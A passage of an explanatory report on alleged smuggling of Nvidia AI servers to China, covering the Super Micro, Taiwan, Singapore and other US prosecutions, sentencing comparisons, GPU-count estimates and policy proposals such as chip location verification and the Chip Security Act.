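BIS can also impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that anyone meant to break the law. The maximum penalty for a violation can be twice the value of the transaction. For the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, the maximum would be about $1 billion, although settlements are often much lower. BIS can restrict a company's right to export as well, which could be worse than a fine for a manufacturer with customers around the world.

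### Taiwan's case over 130 servers

In mid-2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, investigated a different set of Super Micro exports. At the end of June, Charlene Chen reported a second round of raids, whose targets included Super Micro's Taiwan branch, in *Taiwan reportedly expands AI server smuggling probe, searches Supermicro and listed firms* (2026). Super Micro denied that its office had been raided, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026).

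A court then detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of the Taiwanese company Albatron, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*. Gerut later wrote that four Super Micro employees had been detained for questioning in July. Super Micro said it was helping the investigation and was not its target. In *Supermicro: We are cooperating with Taiwan, not under investigation*, Joseph Chen (2026) reported that the company had suspended the employees concerned and said that any misconduct was theirs.

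On 24 August, four days after Super Micro announced the results of its own investigation, Keelung prosecutors filed charges. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported nine defendants, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gave eight in its headline, but most other reports say nine.

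The case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the three in the Manhattan indictment. The defendants allegedly used a company called Flying Tiger Technology to get approval to buy the Nvidia hardware. They then forged documents to convince Nvidia and Super Micro that the servers would go into data centres in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026). Of the 130 servers, 74 reportedly reached customers in China through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers noticed something wrong and stopped the other 56.

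The charges include forgery and breach of trust, which is a crime against the person or company whose interests the defendant was supposed to protect. Keelung's prosecutors are therefore treating the Super Micro employees as having betrayed their employer, which supports the company's claim that its own staff can deceive it. The prosecutors also said the employees knew how strict Super Micro's and Nvidia's controls on sales to China were.

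The case reflects less well on those controls. If the allegations in Manhattan and Keelung are both true, Super Micro employees in Taiwan helped mislead the company in two separate schemes. Both allegedly involved false paperwork about data centres to hide the real destination. The Keelung case is much smaller, with 130 servers compared with the 2,107 units that Sun reported to Liaw after the August 2025 audit. Even so, it suggests that the weakness Company-1 allegedly exploited was not limited to one customer or one co-founder.

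Super Micro told reporters it was cooperating fully, and it dismissed the employees involved. As of the latest reports, the defendants had been charged but not convicted. The Taiwanese authorities have not charged the company.

### Singapore and Megaspeed

Singapore began investigating server sales in February 2025, more than a year before the Manhattan charges. An anonymous tip had led the police to servers that Dell and Super Micro supplied to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. The authorities wanted to know whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be fraud under its own law.

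Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud that month. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four people and four companies, and the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges on 1 July. According to The Edge Singapore, police say three executives of the Aperia group falsely told suppliers that one of the group's companies would be the end user. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro, Dell or Nvidia of wrongdoing, and in this case too, the suppliers were allegedly deceived.

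The inquiry into Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, has been harder on Super Micro. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gives the official account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police suspected that companies under investigation had made false declarations when they bought servers, and that the servers had gone from Malaysia to another country. They investigated Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, but concluded in February 2026 that there was not enough evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a "stern warning" for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

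The US Commerce Department opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. US officials visited the company for a post-shipment verification in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report on a joint statement by the two departments.

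The departments issued that unusual statement on 16 November 2026. A week earlier, in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, Stanciuc (2026) had relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had stopped its inquiry. Both accounts could be true if Commerce stopped its own work and the Justice Department carried on. In *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Greenwood and Cameron (2026) quote the departments as promising to use "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed if it had committed any crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

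The case became front-page news in November because of reports that Alice Huang had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, who is not related to her. He resigned as chief executive that month. Some news organisations also reported suspicions that she was spying for China. Beijing denies this, Reuters could not verify it, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

"Megaspeed is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer," a Super Micro spokesperson told Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*. No public evidence contradicts this, but Megaspeed could still have obtained or handled Super Micro servers through another buyer, as the Chinese customers allegedly did through Company-1.

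The Singapore authorities described Super Micro as a supplier with information relevant to the investigation, but did not say that Megaspeed had bought from it. They said Super Micro had given them only "limited cooperation". The police and state lawyers first complained about this to US officials on 7 July 2025, and the police repeated their request for help several times from September. As of 12 November 2026, Singapore said it had still received little information or assistance.

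Super Micro disputes this. It told Gerut that it had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials, but said of Singapore only that it had volunteered information and engaged with all requests. A company can engage with a request and still refuse to hand over some of what the police want, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Neither side has published the requests or the replies.

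A limited response could have ordinary explanations. Singapore's police generally cannot compel a company in California to hand over its records, so they turned to the US government. A company that expects investigations in several countries may also hesitate to send documents abroad before its lawyers consider how others could use them. But Super Micro has repeatedly cited its cooperation as evidence of good faith, and a foreign government's complaint weakens that claim.

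### The reported inquiry in Manhattan and the share price

In the same November article, Gerut wrote that the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan was reportedly examining whether businesses linked to Alice Huang had helped smuggle Super Micro hardware with Nvidia GPUs into China. As Gerut described it, the suspicion concerned the businesses that may have moved the servers, though some investors thought Super Micro itself was under investigation. Super Micro could be a suspect, a witness or another deceived supplier.

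A grand jury and the SEC have both subpoenaed documents from Super Micro. The grand jury's subpoena delayed Liaw's trial. The SEC's subpoena covers records about the company's customers, including the one in the indictment. The SEC can investigate whether a company misled its shareholders, so it may want to know what Super Micro told them about its sales and export risks. Neither subpoena means that the company has broken the law, and US authorities had not charged it with anything when Gerut's article appeared on 13 November.

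Super Micro's shares fell by nearly 5 per cent in August 2025, when the company reported that its accounting controls were still weak, and by about a third after the charges in March 2026. They were down another 5 per cent on the morning of 16 November, which Moadel (2026), in *Super Micro Falls 5% as Reported DOJ Smuggling Probe Weighs*, attributed to the reported Manhattan inquiry. Two rival server makers, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, were down 4 per cent that morning, so most of the fall may not have been specific to Super Micro.

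## Other prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

Since November 2025, US prosecutors have brought at least four other cases over Nvidia chips allegedly bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions, which matches these four and the Super Micro case. These four cases involve smaller sums than the Super Micro case and, as far as is known, no defendant who worked for a server manufacturer. One began with an attempt to buy from Super Micro.

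### Stanley Zheng and the Thai buyers

Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta allegedly began planning in May 2023 to buy AI servers in California and send them to China through Thailand, while claiming that Thai companies were the buyers. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, according to the Justice Department's March 2026 press release, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

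English had paid more than $20 million of the price by the time the server maker scheduled a compliance review in January 2024. He asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied. In February the chip designer could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that attempt also failed.

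The Justice Department did not name the two American companies in its release. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal investigators, according to the criminal complaint. English was therefore probably trying to buy from Super Micro.

The defendants' messages leave little doubt about what they meant to do. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a note for recruiting partners. It mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said he had already told other people much the same, Zheng answered that they were only talking and nobody could use it as evidence. In fact, such talk is often the main evidence of a conspiracy. None of Liaw's messages quoted in news reports is as explicit as these.

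Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. Prosecutors in Georgia accuse all three of conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. The case started with criminal complaints, in which an agent swears to the facts, and none of the three had entered a plea at that stage.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

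Hsu's plea agreement says he agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million, The Wire China reported. He started in October 2024 with 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

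For the next order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first part in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company. The paperwork described the goods as "adapters", and some of them left through Canada. Prosecutors accuse Gong of directing the relabelling.

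In May 2025 someone told agents about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent and then removed the chips. The buyers thought the agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return if their own people could inspect the goods first. Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspectors. The government set up a warehouse for the inspection and watched on surveillance cameras as the inspectors opened the boxes. The $1 million arrived, and agents detained the goods when three lorries came to collect them.

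*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan, also accuses him of helping to invent a story about the customer so that BIS would release the chips. When someone told one of his employees to put fake labels on another batch, Yuan allegedly objected because he thought they would look suspicious. That employee later gave information to investigators.

According to Fox, the goods the group allegedly sought included Super Micro servers with A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Lenovo. Lenovo told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified his identity and paperwork.

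The $160 million covers both attempted and completed exports. Fox says Hsu's company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs, and agents intercepted some of the ring's goods. The value that reached China was therefore probably well below $160 million.

Gong and Yuan were due to go on trial on 15 June 2026. Lawyers for one of them argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He then withdrew the demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He had not set a new date.

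Liaw's lawyers could make the same request in Manhattan, but they would have little to cite after Hoyt's reversal. Their argument would also be weaker, because Trump's decision concerned the H200, while the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly also included B200s.

### Greg Lui and EarthMade

A week before Sun pleaded guilty, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, 38, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the goods as high-end servers with American GPUs. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that listed false end users and destinations. Exporters did not need a licence to ship the servers to either country at the time, so the shipments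 looked lawful when they left California.

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives an example from the indictment in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company normally collects money for moving goods, so payments on that scale to a server reseller suggest that someone else was the real customer.

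It is unclear how investigators found Lui. One lead may have come from Malaysia, where an alleged accomplice told an official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The FBI's Roman Rozhavsky thanked private companies for their help.

Rozhavsky said Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The other officials quoted in the release mentioned only shipments to China. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money, and none of them requires prosecutors to prove that the buyer was a government. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling count carries up to 10. News outlets had not reported a guilty plea or a trial date as of early December 2026.

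The Justice Department has not named the maker of the servers. Kovar found that EarthMade's website mostly offered Super Micro models, which makes Super Micro a plausible supplier but does not show that it built the ones in the indictment.

### The estate agency in Tampa

The smallest of the four cases involves Janford Realtor, nominally an estate agency in Tampa, Florida. In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, US Attorney Gregory Kehoe called it "a complete front" and asked why an estate agency would be sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand.

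Prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Jing Chen, Cham Li and Brian Raymond in November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China, and that agents stopped another shipment of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s would fill 50 servers with eight GPUs each.

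Raymond, from Alabama, allegedly supplied the hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. He is the closest to an insider in these four cases because he had a legitimate way to obtain the chips, but he could not approve sales at Nvidia or at a server maker.

256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* lists 12 counts against the man. Eight are for money laundering or conspiracy to commit it, and the others are for export violations and smuggling. Several carry up to 20 years in prison each.

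### How the Super Micro case differs

Apart from what Hsu and Sun admitted when they pleaded guilty, everything in this table is an allegation.

| Case | Value | Insider charged at the manufacturer | Shipments | Countries on the way | Deception of US officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Yes, a co-founder and a manager | Reached China | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Dummy servers and lies to an inspector |
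| Lui | More than $300 million | No | Reached China | Malaysia and Singapore | False end users and destinations in documents |
| Zheng | $170 million order, plus a second order | No | None | Thailand | None reported; the lies were to suppliers |
| Gatekeeper | $160 million, including attempts | No | Some reached China, agents seized others | Singapore, Malaysia and Canada | False descriptions of goods, invented story for BIS |
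| Tampa | $3.89 million in payments | No, but a licensed distributor | 400 GPUs exported, 50 stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | False paperwork |

Dennis adds four of these values to get about $974 million, but the total combines the value of servers that allegedly reached China, the value of chips that never left the United States and, in the Tampa case, money received.

The gap in size between the two cases looks smaller when measured in chips. If the Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 cost between $280,000 and $500,000 each and held eight GPUs, that batch contained roughly 8,000 to 14,500 GPUs. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000. But Hsu's purchases were spread over about eight months and agents intercepted some of them, while the Super Micro batch allegedly left within about three weeks. That batch was also only part of Company-1's business.

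The insider's help probably accounts for much of that difference. Around the time English was placing his orders, Company-1 was becoming one of Super Micro's largest customers. Both buyers allegedly said their orders were for Southeast Asia and gave Super Micro false assurances about the end user. English's first order failed after a review that began with a few emailed questions, but a Super Micro co-founder allegedly helped get Company-1's orders approved and its shipments released.

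Zheng's group was also careless, and Nvidia's check helped stop the sale. A more competent outsider might have succeeded. Lui allegedly did so for two years, with either a different supplier or an unsuspecting one. Still, the failed Thai orders suggest Super Micro's compliance staff could recognise a false buyer when nobody senior was vouching for it.

They also hurt Super Micro's position a little. If the company warned the government about buyers posing as Thai firms, it already knew in detail how such a scheme worked when most of the sales to Company-1 took place. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Company-1 is OBON, the next suspicious buyer was also in Thailand.

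Southeast Asia appears in every case because sales to local users in countries such as Thailand generally needed no licence until November 2026. A smuggler therefore only had to lie about the end user. For his first order, however, Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, so Lenovo had no export to check.

In most of the cases, the deception involved false documents or labels. The alleged preparations for the Super Micro inspections were far more extensive, with thousands of dummies and, according to prosecutors, a false identity for Sun when he met the BIS officer. One of the counts Sun admitted, conspiracy to defraud the United States, is not among the reported charges in the other four cases. Lui and Raymond face money-laundering charges that Sun does not.

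### What past sentences suggest for Sun

Public reports up to early December 2026 do not give a prison term for any defendant in the other four chip cases, though someone may have received one. EconoTimes mentions "judgments" in the five prosecutions without naming the defendants, and a federal criminal judgment normally records a conviction and sentence. The same article mentions a ruling that excluded important evidence, without saying in which case.

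Hsu may be one of those already sentenced. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reported that he had agreed to cooperate and that the court would sentence him on 18 February 2026. But the court may have postponed sentencing until he finishes cooperating, since Gong and Yuan were still awaiting trial in June.

Sentences in other cases about illegal exports give a rough idea of what judges do:

| Defendant | Goods and destination | Sentence |
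|---|---|---|
| Milan Dimitrov | Radiation-hardened chips for Russia | Time served, after 38 months in custody |
| Pen Yu | Laboratory products for China | 43 months, later reduced to 30 |
| Gregory Muñoz | The same laboratory products | 18 months |
| Hassan Al Gharawi | Firearms for Iraq | 63 months |

Dimitrov's case is the most like Sun's because he was also a foreign middleman in a scheme to send restricted electronics through a third country, in his case Bulgaria. In February, the Justice Department (2026) announced that he had been sentenced to time served, which was 38 months. Extradition and pre-trial delays partly determined that length, so it may be more than the judge would otherwise have chosen.

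Muñoz was an insider, as Liaw allegedly was, but he received a shorter sentence than Yu, his co-conspirator. The Justice Department's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* lists his offence as conspiracy to commit wire fraud. That offence has a different sentencing guideline from evading export controls, so his 18-month sentence is a poor guide to sentences for the latter. The later cut to Yu's sentence is more relevant to Sun, because courts usually grant such reductions to defendants who help prosecutors.

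Gharawi went to trial in Houston and lost, so he got no credit for pleading guilty. The Justice Department's *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms* gives his sentence as 63 months, which is within the 57-to-71-month range in the example for Sun. Four cases involving very different goods are too few to establish a usual sentence, but they suggest that Sun is more likely to get a few years than anything close to the maximum.

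Sun's lawyers will probably stress his guilty plea and any help he has given. Prosecutors could answer that none of these four men is known to have helped stage thousands of fake machines for an inspection, and that the trade in this case was worth billions. The judge may also want to deter others from a business this profitable. Sun could receive a heavier sentence than Dimitrov unless he cooperates.

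EconoTimes reported on 1 December that a plea agreement of 12 November requires Sun to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. The October reports had left open whether he would cooperate. The November date is puzzling because he pleaded guilty under an agreement on 8 October, but it may be when the document became public. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the terms, so his cooperation seems likely but not certain.

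The same article says Sun is under home detention in New York. Under *Reno v. Koray* (1995), time on bail under such restrictions does not shorten a federal prison sentence, so only his time in jail after his arrest would count. EconoTimes also says Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, which may mean his trial has moved again from March. Even a May trial would probably finish before Sun's sentencing in September.

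Once its length is known, Hsu's sentence will be a better guide to Sun's than any of the four in the table. Like Sun, Hsu was an outside middleman in the Nvidia chip trade, and he pleaded guilty while his co-defendants chose trial. But he admitted less serious charges, with maximum terms of 10 and 5 years, while Sun's export count alone carries up to 20 years.

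## What the case shows about enforcing chip export controls

How much the alleged scheme helped China depends on how many GPUs it delivered and how many China already had. The main public figures for the case are in dollars, so comparing the case with estimates of smuggling requires converting those figures into numbers of GPUs.

### From dollars to GPUs

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases included about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s. That is an average of about $31,250 per GPU, or $250,000 for a server with eight, though prices vary with the GPU model and the size of the order.

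Servers seized in Malaysia had a higher price. In October 2026, customs officers intercepted a shipment worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the number of servers at 30, or about $407,000 each. A reasonable upper limit is $500,000 per server.

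Dividing each sum by the price of a server, and multiplying by eight GPUs, gives these results:

| Price per server | $510 million buys | $2.5 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2,040 servers, 16,300 GPUs | 10,000 servers, 80,000 GPUs |
| $407,000 | 1,250 servers, 10,000 GPUs | 6,140 servers, 49,000 GPUs |
| $500,000 | 1,020 servers, 8,200 GPUs | 5,000 servers, 40,000 GPUs |

The batch that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 therefore held roughly 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs, and all the servers Company-1 bought held 40,000 to 80,000. Some servers sell for less. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported in June on 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), or about US$180,000 each. The table omits this price because it seems too low for B200s.

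Sun told Liaw that the August 2025 audit had covered 2,107 units, but by the same conversion, Company-1 had probably bought at least twice as many servers by then. The auditors may have believed that the rest were running in data centres, or they may have checked only part of the stock.

GPU counts understate the computing power of newer models, so Epoch AI converts the counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second. It counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100s. By this measure, the 80,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, and the spring batch would be equivalent to about 29,000 if it had the same mix of models.

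### How that compares with China's total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

The researchers reached it in two ways. They first added up public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000.

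The other method starts with dealers in China. Journalists had counted dozens of them and asked how much they sold. The researchers assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips. They combined the two methods by running simulations with many possible values for each uncertain number.

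The Super Micro case makes up half of the list of allegations, so comparing it with the total is partly circular. If much less than $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, the first estimate would fall too. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that between half and all of Company-1's purchases reached China, or about 70,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 11 to 21 per cent of their central estimate of all smuggling.

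Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on prosecutors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that only pass through Malaysia. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether Company-1's servers went through Malaysia.

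Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with these. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Its middle estimate was that these chips supplied about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI models.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Company-1's purchases would be about 5 per cent of the central estimate, and the spring batch about 1 per cent.

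Five per cent of a country's supply is a lot for one customer of one server maker. Whether the servers gave China a new capability depends on who got them, and prosecutors have not identified those customers. A single company could have trained large models on the servers, but the gain would have been much smaller if they were split among a hundred small buyers.

No public evidence shows that a military user received servers from Company-1, but restricted chips have reached institutions that work with the armed forces. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* cites Tsinghua University in Beijing as an example, and C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, lists university purchases among the active routes. US officials can refuse a licence without proving military use.

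### Chips that report their location

The proposal with the most support in Congress is to require location verification for GPUs. In the usual design, a landmark server (a computer at a known location) sends the GPU a random number over the internet. The GPU signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply.

Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of two milliseconds must come from within 200 kilometres. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 1,700 kilometres from Bangkok, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Bangkok, and smugglers could only lengthen that time.

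The check would have exposed the missing servers, because a dummy server cannot produce a signature, whatever label it carries. If Company-1 had been required to connect each server within 60 days of delivery, the spring batch would have been overdue by mid-July 2025, before the August audit. That would have been too late to stop the batch. But if servers delivered in 2024 had already gone to China, their failure to connect could have given Super Micro a reason to refuse the spring orders.

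The main weakness of these location checks is that a missing reply doesn't prove a server was diverted, since it could be in a warehouse or on a private network. Company-1 could have claimed that its data centre was behind schedule, and someone would still have had to visit. A slow reply may be due to network congestion rather than distance. Anyone who managed to copy a GPU's secret key could also have another machine reply from Bangkok while the GPU worked in China.

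Experts disagree about the cost of verifying chips' locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the software "feasible and relatively cheap". CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, puts location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The two assessments partly cover different things. The software may be cheap, but a working system also needs landmark servers, a record of where every chip should be, and inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

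CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks its supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It wants an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the servers. In this case, that would have kept Super Micro's sales staff from controlling the servers.

Other critics reject mandatory tracking altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. The Center for AI Safety supports mandatory tracking. It says tracking protects privacy and would let BIS approve more exports, because officials could check afterwards where the chips were.

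Nvidia has not said publicly whether it could track its chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the idea, said the company's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. He said they never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

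The nearest product to chip tracking is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which MIT Technology Review asked the company about in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The software helps data-centre operators monitor their own GPUs, but customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out.

US authorities already use a simpler method. They have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker inside a server could have shown where it went after leaving Company-1's warehouse, even after someone had repacked it in an unmarked box. But the method works only if officials already suspect the shipment, and smugglers who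 open the boxes can look for the device.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks, though not necessarily by the method described above. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

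Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose timed replies, but it could also accept inspections or, according to Newsroom America, statements by the companies. A rule that relied on company statements would have done little in this case, because Company-1 allegedly lied about other things.

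*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The December 2025 inspection supports that criticism, because Sun and Broker-1 allegedly had time to prepare for it.

The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government about possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Depending on the final wording, that duty might not cover a server maker such as Super Micro. If it had covered Super Micro in October 2024, the company might have had to tell BIS about its doubts when it first stopped shipments to Company-1 that month.

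Supporters are trying to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed a version for the House bill that would have the Commerce Department first assess the possible mechanisms. In July, Sen. Banks's office reproduced a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that senators planned to include the act in their version of the defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

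The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. His support improves the act's chances, but the act was not law in early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

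### Mandatory checks on buyers

A law could also specify what a seller must check before it ships AI servers. At present, a company that ignores warning signs can be liable, but it largely decides which questions to ask. A stricter rule might require proof of who owns the buyer, a lease confirmed by the landlord, and a letter from the electricity supplier.

These checks would have tested the false leases before the servers shipped. They would take a few days of staff time on an order worth millions, and honest buyers with unfinished buildings would wait longer.

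A rule like this fails if the people who want the sale can also influence the checks, as Liaw and Chang allegedly did. An outside firm would be harder to influence, particularly if it reported to BIS and the seller could not replace it after a bad result.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls for stronger due-diligence laws in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). No general law of this kind was in force in December 2026. The January rule on H200 sales requires some checks, but only for licensed exports to China.

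### More inspectors abroad

BIS is short of people. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained", and the FDD wants Congress to increase them. Inspectors based in Southeast Asia could visit a buyer's data centre before the first large delivery and return without much warning.

The only US inspection of Company-1 in published accounts of the case took place in December 2025, after the servers had allegedly gone. Inspectors visiting a year earlier might have found that there was no data centre big enough for the servers. But sending more inspectors would not have helped if they had only counted labels.

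Hiring inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the goods. If we assume that an inspector abroad costs $500,000 a year, including housing and travel, ten would cost about as much per year as 12 of the Malaysian servers. But the cost rises with every new data centre, so CSET prefers automatic location checks for routine monitoring and human inspectors for suspicious cases.

### Rewards for informants

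The scheme allegedly needed about 100 people to stage the dummy servers and others to repack the real ones. Any of them could have noticed something odd, and a large reward might have persuaded one to report it.

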